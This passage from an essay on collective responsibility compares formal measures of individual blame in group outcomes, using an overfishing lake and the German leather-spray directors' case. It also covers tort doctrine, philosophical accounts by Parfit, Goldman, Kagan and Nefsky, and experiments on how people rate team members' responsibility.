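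Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think moral responsibility involves causation and intention as well as this number. Each fisherman's overfishing was part of a cause of the collapse, since the lake would have survived if he and any four others had held back. But he did not intend the collapse. On their definition, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if he would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus at lunch. He intends Rufus's death, but not that of Sibella, who is at the same table, because he would have planted the bomb even if it could not hurt her. A fisherman who wants the catch would likewise have overfished even if this could not affect the stock, so causation is the only one of the three ingredients that applies to him.

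If one man had owned all ten boats, he could have kept five in harbour, and his degree of blameworthiness, ignoring costs, would be 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, but they do not say how to divide the group's blame among its members.

### What the group could have changed

Friedenberg and Halpern developed that suggestion into a definition. They compare two epistemic states instead of two acts. E₁ contains the probabilities as they stood, and E₂ contains the probabilities that would have resulted from some attempt to coordinate. For a group G, the degree of blameworthiness relative to E₂ is

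gb(G, E₁, E₂, φ) = δ(E₁, E₂, φ) × (N − max(c(G, E₂) − c(G, E₁), 0))/N,

where δ(E₁, E₂, φ) is how much less likely φ is in E₂ than in E₁, or 0 if it is no less likely. The cost c(G, E₂) covers both the effort of coordinating and the expected cost of what the members then do. As before, one takes the alternative that gives the highest value.

The fishermen might have lobbied politicians for a limit on catches, installed sensors to monitor each boat, or fined anyone who took too much. Modelling every step of such a campaign would be very hard, so Friedenberg and Halpern represent it only by its cost and its effect on the probabilities. They ask whether the fishermen could have coordinated, regardless of whether the fishermen would have wanted to.

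If coordination takes no effort, any five fishermen could have saved the lake by agreeing to hold back, so every group of five or more has a degree of blame of 1 and every smaller group has 0. Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide the blame among individuals. If the fishermen join an agreement in random order, the fifth to join saves the lake. Each of the ten is equally likely to be fifth, so each gets 1/10 of the blame.

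They justify the Shapley value by three conditions. *Efficiency* requires the individual shares to add up to the blame of the whole group. *Symmetry* requires that renaming the agents does not change their shares. *Strong monotonicity* requires that if an agent adds at least as much to every group's blameworthiness in one situation as in another, the agent's share is at least as large in the first situation. H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. For ten identical fishermen, efficiency and symmetry alone give each a share of 1/10.

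Efficiency is the condition most open to dispute. D. E. Cooper argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility cannot always be divided, and compared it to the flavour of a stew, to which no ingredient contributes a definite amount. This objection is weaker for the fishermen, who all did the same thing, than for a group whose members had different roles. Friedenberg and Halpern also cite work by Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to torts in which the damage each person does depends on what earlier people did. They found that the results fit some past court decisions well.

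The cost of coordinating can greatly affect how blameworthy the group is. Suppose an agreement costs £1,000 for each man who joins it, including his lost catch, and N is £20,000. Five men could save the lake for £5,000, so the group's degree of blameworthiness falls to 0.75 and each man's share to 0.075. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination may be so expensive that the group is hardly blameworthy at all. The expense is a reasonable excuse if the fishermen could not help it, but a poor one if they had abolished their annual meeting so that nobody could ask them to limit their catches. We would then have to assess that decision separately, much as we blame a drunk driver for drinking before he drove.

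Friedenberg and Halpern's numerical example shows how these costs work within a group. A committee of seven votes on a bill that everyone thinks should pass. The bill needs four yes votes, but five members vote no to please their constituents. Member 1, one of the five, thinks that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thinks that n members could have used social pressure to raise every other member's chance by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000.

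If all seven had applied pressure, the bill's chance of passing would have risen by 0.453. The total cost of 700 reduces this to 0.390, which is the group's degree and implies that N is 5,000. Member 1's share is 0.073. If changing her own vote would have cost only 500, her share would be 0.120 but the group's degree would stay the same, because her vote matters most in small groups, which cannot apply much pressure.

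Her degree of blame can also rise when the group's falls. If each person's pressure adds 3 percentage points instead of 5, the group's degree drops to 0.317 but hers rises to 0.079. The others could have done less without her, so her vote matters more.

A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still gets a blame score of 0.022, because she could have pressured the others and did not. So a fisherman who limits his own catch may still be partly to blame for the collapse if he could have persuaded his neighbours to do the same.

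It is less clear whose beliefs should count when the agent is a group. Friedenberg and Halpern say that one could use the beliefs of a particular member, or those that society thinks a reasonable person should have. Naumov (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, argues that a group is to blame only if it knew that it could prevent the outcome and knew how. Suppose the fishermen don't know how many of them the lake can support. Any five could have saved it by holding back, but they would not have known that five was enough, so no group of five is to blame under Naumov's condition. The whole group could still be to blame if they all knew that the lake would survive if nobody overfished. Friedenberg and Halpern would instead assign the five a degree of blame that depends on how likely they thought five was to be enough. That seems better, since people who think a plan has a 90% chance of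 working have little excuse for not trying it.

### Three numbers for one fisherman

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives a third answer. Nine other men overfished, and a fisherman is pivotal if exactly five others overfish, so four of the nine would have to hold back to make him pivotal. His degree of responsibility is therefore 1/(4 + 1) = 1/5. Since he was certain of what the others would do, his degree of blame is also 1/5.

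If we ignore costs, he gets 0 from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 1/10 from Friedenberg and Halpern, and 1/5 from Chockler and Halpern. These numbers measure different things. The 0 measures how much he expected the lake's fate to depend on his own choice, which is what a fisherman needs to know when deciding whether he can save the lake by himself. The 1/10 is his share of the blame for a disaster that the ten could have prevented together, and could be used to divide the cost of restocking the lake. The 1/5 measures how far he was from being able to save the lake by himself. Since five men would have had to hold back, a warden could use it to see how far the fleet had exceeded what the lake could sustain.

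The difference between the measures becomes clearer if we change how many fishermen it takes to ruin the lake. In every row below, all ten overfish, each is certain that the others will, and we ignore costs.

| Number who must overfish to ruin the lake | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Friedenberg and Halpern | Chockler and Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 6 | 0 | 1/10 | 1/5 |
| 9 | 0 | 1/10 | 1/2 |
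| 10 | 1 | 1/10 | 1 |

The number Chockler and Halpern assign to each fisherman rises steadily as more fishermen are needed to empty the lake. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's number stays at 0 until all ten are needed, then jumps to 1. Friedenberg and Halpern's number never changes, because the group could have saved the lake in every case and its ten members are all alike.

Felsenthal and Machover's objection to equal shares applies to the last row, where each fisherman could have saved the lake alone but gets only 1/10. Friedenberg and Halpern's measure is useful when no individual can change the outcome alone, but it cannot replace the individual measure when someone can. One could give each fisherman the larger of the two numbers, which would be 1/10 in the first three rows and 1 in the last. The degrees in the last row would then add up to ten, so they would no longer be shares of a total.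 Using the larger number fits Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's suggestion that people judge an agent both as an individual and as a member of a group.

### Avoiding a part in the collapse

These calculations leave out the question of whether a fisherman should have avoided contributing to the collapse even if he could not prevent it. That question is central to *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009), a working paper published in *Mind* in 2012. Braham and van Hees hold an agent responsible for an outcome if his act was a cause of it by the NESS test and he had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make him a cause.

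The working paper makes this precise by giving each act an *avoidance potential*. This is the number of combinations of choices, among those the other agents might reasonably make, in which the act would not be a cause of the outcome. Braham and van Hees count only combinations that belong to an equilibrium, such as one in which nobody could do better by changing only his own choice. An agent is responsible if his act was a cause and he had a reasonable alternative with a higher avoidance potential.

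In their example, two snipers shoot and kill the same victim, and the second was certain to shoot whatever the first did. The first could not have saved the victim, but he could have avoided being one of the killers, so he is responsible.

The same reasoning applies to the lake. Each fisherman does better for himself by overfishing, whatever the others do, so the only case to consider is the one in which the other nine overfish. If the tenth overfishes too, his act is a cause, because he belongs to a set of six that was enough to ruin the lake. If he stays ashore, he is not a cause, so overfishing has an avoidance potential of 0 and staying ashore has one of 1. By this test all ten fishermen are responsible, although each scores 0 on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure.

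Braham and van Hees call an alternative *eligible* if one could reasonably demand it. If a fisherman's family would starve without his catch, staying ashore is not eligible, and he is not responsible unless he had some less drastic way to avoid being a cause. Under this rule, a sacrifice has no effect on responsibility until it is too much to ask, and then it removes responsibility altogether, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's discount reduces blame gradually as the sacrifice grows.

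Eligibility can also leave no one responsible. The philosopher Philip Pettit described three workers who must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They vote separately on whether there is a serious danger, whether the device would work and whether they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker votes no on a different question and so opposes the plan. But every question gets a majority of yes votes, so the plan passes. Each worker could have avoided being a cause by voting no on every question. Braham and van Hees agree with Pettit that none of the three is responsible, but only if it is unreasonable to ask people to vote against their own beliefs. Otherwise, all three are responsible.

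In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees later used the term *responsibility void* for an outcome for which nobody is responsible. They distinguished this from fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of an outcome, and showed that the two problems are logically connected in a large class of cases. The fishermen do not create a void as long as each could reasonably have held back.

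### Lowering the chance of the collapse comes first

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) objects that an agent can lower his chance of being a cause by making the outcome more likely. In his example, two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb. One detonator works if only the first switch is on, another works if only the second is on, and a third works whenever the first is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn his switch on. He turns his own switch on, which guarantees an explosion.

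If the first assassin's switch is on as well, the third detonator sets off the bomb and the second assassin's choice is not a cause, so he has only a 40% chance of causing the explosion. If he had left his switch off, the bomb would have exploded only if the first assassin's switch was on. In that case, two detonators would have worked, one of them because the second switch was off, so leaving it off would have had a 60% chance of being a cause. By turning it on, the second assassin minimised his chance of being a cause while raising the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%. Braham and van Hees's condition therefore excuses him, which is clearly wrong.

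Beckers shows that leaving a switch off counts as a cause even when another detonator would have set off the bomb anyway. This holds under all three definitions of causation he considers, including Halpern's modified definition and the NESS test that Braham and van Hees rely on.

A fisherman can face a similar choice without any strange wiring. Suppose he knows that the other nine will overfish if he stays home. If he goes out and overfishes too, he has a one in ten chance of persuading five of them to go home, in which case only five men overfish and the lake survives. Going out therefore lowers the chance of collapse from 100% to 90%, but it raises his own chance of being a cause from at most 10% to 90%. If he goes out and fails to persuade them, Braham and van Hees's condition counts against him, because he could have stayed home. That seems unfair, since he took the only chance of saving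 the lake.

Beckers still thinks that the chance of being a cause matters when the agent cannot affect the outcome. If every member of a highly trained firing squad is certain that the others will kill the prisoner, no shot changes the chance of death, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition would leave nobody responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable. He holds an agent who did a responsible for φ if a caused φ and the agent believed that some alternative a′ satisfied one of two conditions:

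- Pr(φ | a) > Pr(φ | a′), or
- Pr(φ | a) = Pr(φ | a′) and Pr(a causes φ) > Pr(a′ causes φ).

Lowering the chance of the outcome therefore takes priority, and lowering the chance of being a cause matters only when the options make the outcome equally likely. The fisherman who goes out to persuade the others is not responsible if he fails, because his only alternative would have made the collapse more likely. In the original story, the lake is lost whatever one fisherman does, so only his chance of being a cause matters. All ten fishermen are responsible because each was certain to be a cause if he overfished and could have been certain to avoid this by staying ashore.

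Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. For an agent who meets his conditions, let a″ be the act that makes φ least likely, with ties going to the act least likely to cause it. The degree is

[Pr(φ | a) − Pr(φ | a″)] + α × max(0, Pr(a causes φ) − Pr(a″ causes φ)),

where α sets how much being a cause matters compared with making the outcome more likely. For each fisherman this is 0 + α × (1 − 0) = α. The formula therefore gives no independent answer in this case. With α = 1/10 it matches Friedenberg and Halpern's number and with α = 1/5 it matches Chockler and Halpern's, but Beckers does not fix a value for α.

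He also leaves out what an agent would have had to give up by acting differently, because he takes responsibility to be a weaker notion than blame. A fisherman who overfished to feed his family is responsible by his definition, though he may not deserve blame. Beckers says that Hein Duijf's *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility* (2023) surveys many possible conditions for responsibility and the logical relations between them, rather than defending one.

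### The fisherman who stays ashore

Now suppose that one fisherman stays ashore, although he knows that the other nine will ruin the lake without him. He loses a season's catch and saves no fish that would otherwise have survived. If costs are ignored and he had no way of influencing the others, the accounts judge him and the nine as follows:

| Account | The man ashore | Each of the other nine |
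|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | 0 | 0 |
| Friedenberg and Halpern | 0 | 1/9 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 0 | 1/4 |
| Braham and van Hees | Not responsible | Responsible |
| Beckers | 0 | α |

Only Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure fails to distinguish the man who held back from the men who emptied the lake, because none of the ten expected his own choice to matter. Friedenberg and Halpern's account clears him because he could have contributed nothing more to an agreement, but it would give him a share of the blame if he could have persuaded the others. Braham and van Hees's account and Beckers's account clear him because he took no part in the collapse. Chockler and Halpern's account clears him because he was not a cause. It also raises the degree of responsibility of each of the others from 1/5 to 1/4, because only three more men would now have to hold back before one of the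 rest became pivotal.

A fisherman who stays ashore might wonder whether he still contributes to the lake's collapse if a newcomer takes his place at the dock and overfishes instead. Surprisingly, the ordinary NESS test, applied step by step, counts his staying ashore as a cause. His absence was a necessary part of what let the newcomer fish, and the newcomer's fishing was a necessary part of a set of six that ruined the lake.

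Beckers rejects the ordinary test because of cases like this one. His *counterfactual NESS* definition adds that an act is a cause only if the alternative act would not have led to the same outcome by the same route or by part of it. If the fisherman had gone out, he would have helped to ruin the lake directly, without the extra step through the newcomer, so his staying ashore is not a cause. Overfishing would have been a cause, because staying ashore leads to the collapse only by the longer route. A fisherman who overfishes therefore can't excuse himself by saying that someone else would have done it if he hadn't.

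However, Beckers's strict order of priority creates a different excuse. A fisherman might believe that going out gives him a one in a million chance of persuading enough of the others to stop. Overfishing would then make the collapse very slightly less likely than staying ashore would. This breaks the tie, so his near certainty of helping to ruin the lake no longer counts, and his degree of responsibility drops from α to 0. An excuse that depends on a one in a million chance is too easy to find. It would be better to weigh his chance of saving the lake against his chance of helping to ruin it from the start, so that only a real prospect of saving it could justify going out.

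## Directors who voted unanimously to keep a harmful product on sale

Criminal defendants also use the fishermen's excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. The classic German example is the leather-spray judgment (*Lederspray-Urteil*), which the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH) gave on 6 July 1990 (2 StR 549/89). A company's directors had jointly declined to recall a dangerous product, and more customers fell ill. The court had to decide whether each director was liable for the injuries, although none could have ordered a recall alone.

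The parent company made sprays for treating leather, and two subsidiaries sold them. From late autumn 1980, customers reported coughing, breathing trouble, nausea and fever after using them. Doctors usually found fluid in the patients' lungs, and some patients needed intensive care. The company changed its recipe twice and went back to an earlier supplier for one ingredient, but the reports continued. In April 1981 it stopped making and selling some of the sprays, then started again within days because its own laboratory had found nothing.

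On 12 May 1981 the parent company's four directors held a special meeting. The head of the central laboratory told them that a recall was unnecessary and that tests had so far found no sign that the sprays were toxic. He suggested outside tests and better warnings on the cans. The directors agreed unanimously, and decided to consider a recall only if the tests showed a genuine defect or a demonstrable risk to consumers. The directors in charge of the two subsidiaries later learned of the decision and adopted it. The company began a recall only in September 1983, after the federal health authorities had intervened.

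The trial court in Mainz convicted two of the parent company's directors, identified in the judgment as S. and Dr. Sch., and the two subsidiary directors, W. and D. Of the parent company's other two directors, one had died and the other faced separate proceedings. The court held the four liable for 38 injuries after the meeting, which it treated as intentional because they had accepted the risk, and for negligently causing up to four earlier ones. S. and Dr. Sch. each received a suspended prison sentence of eighteen months, W. a suspended sentence of one year, and D. a fine. The BGH partly corrected how the trial court had counted the offences, but upheld these convictions and acquitted the chemist.

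Nobody identified the substance that made people ill. The BGH held that this did not matter, because the trial court had properly ruled out every cause other than the sprays. Satzger (2014), in *Kausalität und Gremienentscheidungen*, accepts ruling out other causes as a way of weighing evidence but thinks courts will rarely be able to do so convincingly. Even if the sprays caused the injuries, it does not follow that any particular director caused them.

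### What one director could have done

The BGH rejected the trial court's assumption that each director could have ordered the recall himself. The parent company's directors could act only together and decided by majority. If the others outvoted S., they had to suspend the decision, and the chairman of the supervisory board had the final say. Each director therefore had a narrower duty to do everything possible and reasonable to get the board to decide on a recall, and none of them had done anything.

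The narrower duty made causation harder to establish. German courts normally count a failure to act as a cause only if the required act would have prevented the harm. Many scholars think it is enough if the act would have made the harm considerably less likely, but the BGH noted that the courts had not followed them. It therefore had to ask whether the board would have decided on a recall, whether the recall would have reached the shops in time, and whether the shopkeepers would have obeyed it. The trial court had settled the last two questions from the evidence. The first was harder, because a director who argued for a recall might have lost the vote.

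For the 38 later injuries, the BGH treated the directors as *co-perpetrators*, people who commit an offence together and each answer for what the others did. The directors could fulfil their duty to recall the sprays only by acting together, and they had jointly decided not to. Each was therefore liable for the whole failure, regardless of whether his own vote could have brought about a recall.

The court needed a different argument for the earlier injuries, because it did not treat the directors as co-perpetrators of negligence. It relied on the principle that when several people's acts bring about a result only in combination, each act is a cause, and it applied the same principle to failures to act. A director who does not contribute to a necessary joint decision helps to cause the failure to make it, and he cannot excuse himself by saying that his colleagues would have outvoted him. Otherwise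 every director could escape liability by pointing to the others' equally wrongful inaction, which the court thought was obviously wrong.

Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each director is also partly responsible. Suppose a recall needed three of the four votes, and the chairman would have backed any three directors who wanted one. After a 4–0 vote against a recall, two directors would have had to change sides before a third director's vote could decide the matter, so each director's degree of responsibility is 1/3. The degree stays at 1/3 if the chairman would always have sided with S., because S. could then have been one of the two who changed.

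The Shapley value reflects the extra power S. would have had if a recall had required his vote. If any three of the four directors could have obtained a recall, each gets 1/4. If S. had to be one of the three, he gets 1/2 and each of the others gets 1/6. The BGH accepted that S. dominated the board and that a decision against him seemed practically impossible, but held that this did not reduce the other directors' legal responsibility. At most, it could affect what they could reasonably be required to do.

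### Is acting together enough?

Hardly anyone thinks the BGH should have acquitted the directors, but German scholars still dispute its reasoning. Narjes (2019), in *Die Kausalität bei Gremienbeschlüssen*, reports that the criminal lawyer Ingeborg Puppe was the first to object that the BGH had not established that each director was a cause. People become co-perpetrators by contributing to an offence, so a court seems to need to find a causal contribution before it can call someone a co-perpetrator. On this view, the BGH was wrong to treat each director as a cause because they were co-perpetrators.

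Defenders reply that the co-perpetrators' acts need to cause the result only when taken together. A lookout, for instance, may take part in a burglary that would have succeeded without him. They require each person's contribution to be essential, but it need not be causal. Narjes answers that nobody can tell whether a contribution was essential without first knowing whether it was causal. This seems too strict, since we can identify the lookout's role in the plan without knowing whether the burglars needed him. But the defenders' reply then depends on there having been a plan.

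A vote does not always involve a common plan. Narjes points out that committee members who vote at the same moment may only hope that the others agree with them. This objection is weaker in the case of the leather-spray directors, who discussed the reports at a meeting and agreed on what to do instead of a recall. It would be much stronger if they had voted by secret ballot without talking to each other.

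The BGH did not always use this solution. A later case concerned members of the East German Politburo who had deliberately failed to stop the killing of people trying to flee the country. According to Narjes, the court held each member criminally liable because he, alongside the others, had failed in his own duty, so it did not need to treat them as co-perpetrators.

The argument about the negligent injuries has a different weakness. Satzger calls it purely result-oriented, which is a little harsh, because the court did state a principle before saying that any other result would be wrong. But the principle fits cases where the harm requires every contribution. In Satzger's example, two people independently put a small dose of poison into someone's coffee, and only the two doses together are lethal, so each dose is a cause even by the but-for test. The directors cast four votes when two were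 enough to block the recall, so no single vote passes that test.

Some scholars defend the but-for test by describing the decision more precisely. They say that without one director's vote, the board would have made a different decision, 3–1 instead of 4–0. Satzger rejects this because the legally relevant result is the customer's injury, and a 3–1 decision would have injured the customer just as badly. The same objection applies to the election model that gives each winning total its own variable. In that model, a single voter in an 11–0 election is pivotal for the exact total, which nobody cared about.

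Satzger's own solution combines two kinds of causation. Each vote works together with enough others to make a majority, like the small doses of poison. The votes beyond that majority are alternatives to one another, like two doses that are each lethal. Removing any single surplus vote wouldn't change the result, but removing all of them along with a vote that the majority needs would. Every vote for the decision is therefore a cause. This solution is close to the NESS test, and it works for negligence as well as intention because it doesn't require a common plan.

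### Two fires, and three people leaning on a car

American tort law reached a similar result in cases about fires. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for the whole loss, because if each of two wrongdoers could use the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape liability and the innocent victim would bear the loss. The BGH gave essentially the same reason for refusing to let the directors use each other's conduct as a defence.

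Section 27 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, gives the general rule that each of several acts counts as a factual cause if each alone would have caused the harm at the same time. As written, the rule covers the two fires but not the directors' votes, because one director's opposition could not have blocked a recall that the other three supported.

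The commentary on section 27 fills the gap with an example in which three people carelessly lean on a parked car at the same time and push it over the edge of a mountain road. One person's weight would not have moved the car, but the weight of any two would have. Each of the three is a factual cause. No one person's weight was necessary or sufficient, and neither was any one director's vote.

Weskamm (2026) notes that the supreme courts of the United States and the United Kingdom have recently recognised such contributions as causes. Weskamm is surprised that German scholars rarely discuss them, since the debate about liability for climate change depends on the issue. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), the UK Supreme Court imagined twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough, and thought it appropriate to call each person's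 part a cause. Weskamm considers the NESS test as a basis for such decisions but proposes a modified but-for test instead.

These rules determine only whether someone is a cause, so adding more people does not make anyone less of a cause. If a hundred people had leaned on the car, the first three would still be factual causes in the same sense, although Chockler and Halpern would give each person a degree of responsibility of only 1/99.

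### Owing the whole loss and bearing a share of it

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the law often ignores degrees of responsibility like these. In their example, Suzy's and Billy's stones hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same instant, and either stone would have broken it. Each thrower has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Under *joint and several liability*, a traditional rule of American tort law, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money, rather than just the $50 that matches her degree of responsibility.

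Under full liability, Ned can demand the whole $100 from either Suzy or Billy, but he can collect only $100 in total. If Suzy pays it, she can usually claim part of it, perhaps half, back from Billy. Lawyers call this a claim for *contribution*, and it determines how she and Billy divide the cost.

The two rules also differ in who bears the risk that a thrower cannot pay. If Ned could collect only $50 from each thrower, he would lose $50 whenever one of them could not pay. Joint and several liability makes Suzy bear that risk instead, which is reasonable because she helped to break the bottle and Ned did nothing wrong. This reason would be just as strong if everyone agreed that Billy was more to blame, because it concerns who should bear the loss when someone cannot pay.

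Chockler and Halpern also ask whether the law should treat the case differently if it takes two stones to break the bottle. Each thrower's degree of responsibility is then 1 instead of 1/2, but the payments don't change. The bottle is still worth $100, Ned can still recover all of it from either thrower, and an equal division still leaves each paying $50. At most, the *ratio* between the degrees could help a court divide the cost when one person's contribution mattered more.

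German civil law makes the same distinction. People who are jointly responsible for a tort each owe the victim the full damages, but among themselves they pay equal shares unless there is a reason to divide the cost differently. Suppose a customer with damaged lungs wins €60,000 from the four directors. She can demand all of it from one of them, who can then recover €15,000 from each of the other three. If one of those three has no money, the remaining directors split his share, and each pays €20,000 in total.

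The shares do not have to be equal. Under the American Law Institute's rules on apportionment, courts should consider the nature of each person's conduct, including how aware he was of the risk, and how strongly that conduct was causally connected with the harm. A degree of responsibility could be evidence of the strength of the causal connection, but not of the nature of the conduct. A director who had seen the hospital reports and kept them from his colleagues should pay more than they do, even though all four votes were equally far from being decisive.

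Full liability becomes harder to defend when there are thousands of wrongdoers. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a man had possessed two images of the sexual abuse of a child, which thousands of other people also possessed. The victim's losses were about $3.4 million, and would have been practically the same without him. The US Supreme Court held that he had to pay some of the losses but not all of them, and told the lower courts to base the amount on his relative role in causing them. Many American states have also limited joint and several liability, so that some defendants owe only their own share.

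None of this applies directly to the directors' punishment, because prison sentences are not shares of a fixed total. S. and Dr. Sch. each received their own sentence, and convicting a fifth director would not have entitled the others to shorter ones. A criminal court can therefore find that four people each deserve punishment for the same injuries without deciding how their responsibility adds up.

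### Harm that people do only together

A rule that stops wrongdoers from blaming one another may be useful even if their votes made no moral difference. Several philosophers have tried to explain why voting against the recall would be wrong in itself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit calls it a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes the victim worse off, given what the other does, but together they kill him. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

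To exclude uninvolved people, Parfit holds that the people who together do the harm are the *smallest* group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. Without this restriction, the group could include a passing stranger who has done nothing, because the two shooters and the stranger could also have prevented the death in this way.

If three votes were enough for a recall, the leather-spray board had four smallest groups rather than one, because any three of the four directors could have prevented the injuries by voting differently. The obvious fix is to include everyone who belongs to at least one of these groups, which means all four directors. Each group's votes also count as a cause under Halpern's modified definition, so each director is involved for the same reason that his vote is part of a cause.

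Parfit's claim still applies to a director who knew that his vote could not matter, but it establishes only that the vote may be wrong. Parfit himself warns against deciding what to do by treating each member's share of a group's result as what that member achieved. In his example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. One of the four could instead save ten other people elsewhere, and a fifth person is ready to take his place. If he credits himself with a quarter of the rescue, or twenty-five lives, he will stay on the platform and let the ten die needlessly.

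Alvin Goldman's *Why Citizens Should Vote* (1999) argues that a vote can contribute to a result even if the other votes would have been enough. Goldman compares votes to forces that push an object in opposite directions. The object moves in the direction of the greater force, and every push in that direction contributes to the movement. In the same way, he argues, people who vote for a winning candidate are partly causally responsible for the victory and can deserve credit or blame for it. By this reasoning, all four directors contributed to blocking the recall, however many votes were needed to block it.

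Goldman thinks that people who abstain can also bear some responsibility, because they could have voted for the other side. In the German *Mannesmann* case, a member of a supervisory board abstained from a vote on unlawful bonuses that would have passed even if he had opposed them. According to Satzger, the BGH thought that he might be a co-perpetrator because he agreed with the decision and his abstention amounted to a yes vote. Satzger objects that an abstention normally expresses no agreement, and that removing any number of abstentions would not change the result. He would hold an abstainer responsible for failing to vote no only if the abstainer had a duty to prevent the harm and a no vote would have prevented it.

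Goldman's comparison explains how a director can share responsibility for an outcome he could not change, but whether it gives him a reason to vote differently is less clear. If the recall is certain to fail, voting for it may seem only to keep him from sharing the blame, without helping the customers. A defender can answer that the directors already owed those customers a duty to work for a recall, and that people can fail in a duty even when fulfilling it would not have changed the outcome. That is a good answer for directors, but it relies on their position in the company, not just on their contribution to the outcome.

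### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that a small chance of triggering a large harm can make an act wrong, even if the act will probably make no difference. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases don't change how many chickens farmers raise, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold should therefore expect each purchase to add one chicken on average.

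For the board, suppose that any three votes would have secured a recall and that a director thinks each of his three colleagues will independently support one with probability q. His vote decides the matter if exactly two of them do, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). If we assume that a recall and an end to sales would have prevented all 38 later injuries, his vote for a recall has the following expected effect:

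| Chance that each colleague supports a recall | Chance that his vote decides | Injuries prevented on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.375 | 14.25 |
| 10% | 0.027 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Even if he thinks each colleague has only a 10% chance of supporting a recall, he can expect his vote to prevent about one injury. The company would pay for a recall only if it happened, so the small chance of casting the deciding vote reduces the expected cost and the expected benefit by the same proportion. If the recall is worth its cost, voting for it is better than voting against it whenever that chance is above zero, unless voting for it has its own downside, such as losing his colleagues' goodwill. The BGH thought the recall was clearly worth its cost, since the sprays made up only about 6 to 8% of the parent company's sales and the injuries could be life-threatening.

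Julia Nefsky objects, in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), that Kagan has not shown that every collective harm has a trigger. Many people may together cause serious harm although no single act makes anyone noticeably worse off. The objection is important in cases such as pollution, but not for the board, where the third vote for a recall is a clear trigger. Kagan's difficulty with the board is the case in the last row of the table, where a director knows that all his colleagues will oppose the recall. His vote then has no chance of preventing an injury, so Kagan's argument gives him no reason to vote for the recall. His degree of blameworthiness, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define it, is zero for the same reason.

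Nefsky's own proposal, in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), is that an act can help bring about an outcome without being decisive. The act can help only if, when the agent acts, the outcome might still fail to come about partly because too few people act that way. A vote for a recall could therefore help while the other directors were still undecided, even if it did not change the result. But if the other three have already cast binding votes against the recall, it will fail whatever the fourth director does, so his vote can no longer help.

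Real directors are rarely in that position before a meeting starts. Even when a director's vote can't decide the matter, his arguments may change his colleagues' minds. The BGH held that directors must do everything possible and reasonable, which includes arguing as well as voting, and none of the leather-spray directors had proposed a recall. A director who kept silent because he was sure he would lose was assuming the outcome of a discussion he could have started.

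If the other three directors' votes are final, Parfit's and Goldman's reasons still count against voting with them, since the fourth director would be taking part in the harm. Voting for the recall usually has little downside for him, so even a weak reason may be enough. But suppose the others offer to print a stronger warning on all new cans if he makes the decision unanimous. His vote can't bring about a recall, and accepting the offer will protect some customers. He should accept if he has no better way to protect them, although his vote will then be part of what kept the older cans in the shops.

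## Experiments on how people judge team members and voters

Under the 1/(k+1) rule, a director who joined his three colleagues in refusing a recall has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. His degree would have been 1 if only he and one colleague had refused. Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people also judge someone more responsible the closer he was to being pivotal, usually by asking participants to rate the members of small teams and committees. The ratings follow this pattern, but they also depend on things the rule leaves out.

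### Counting triangles in a team of four

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) ran the first test of the rule in *Spreading the blame*. Each of the 69 participants played ten rounds of a game with three computer-controlled teammates. In each round, participants had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. They then saw everyone's answers and whether the team had won, and rated each player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10.

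Different groups of participants played under different rules. In the *sum* condition, the team lost if the players' errors added up to more than 6. In the *least* condition, it lost if the least accurate player was off by more than 2. In the *most* condition, it won only if at least one player gave the exact answer.

Suppose a team loses in the *least* condition because John is off by 4 and Toby by 3, while Mark is off by 2 and Kathy by 1. Correcting only John's or only Toby's answer would not have saved the round, so neither is responsible under the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern's rule gives each of them 1/2, or 5 on the ten-point scale, because each was one change away from being pivotal. A third rule sets each player's rating equal to the size of their error, so John gets 4, Toby 3, Mark 2 and Kathy 1.

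Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared each rule's predictions with each participant's 40 ratings. The median correlation was 0.61 for Chockler and Halpern's rule, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching by error. Chockler and Halpern's rule best fit the ratings of 52 participants, and matching by error best fit those of the other 17. Chockler and Halpern's rule did well for a formula with no adjustable parameters, since it had to fit both wins and losses under all three conditions.

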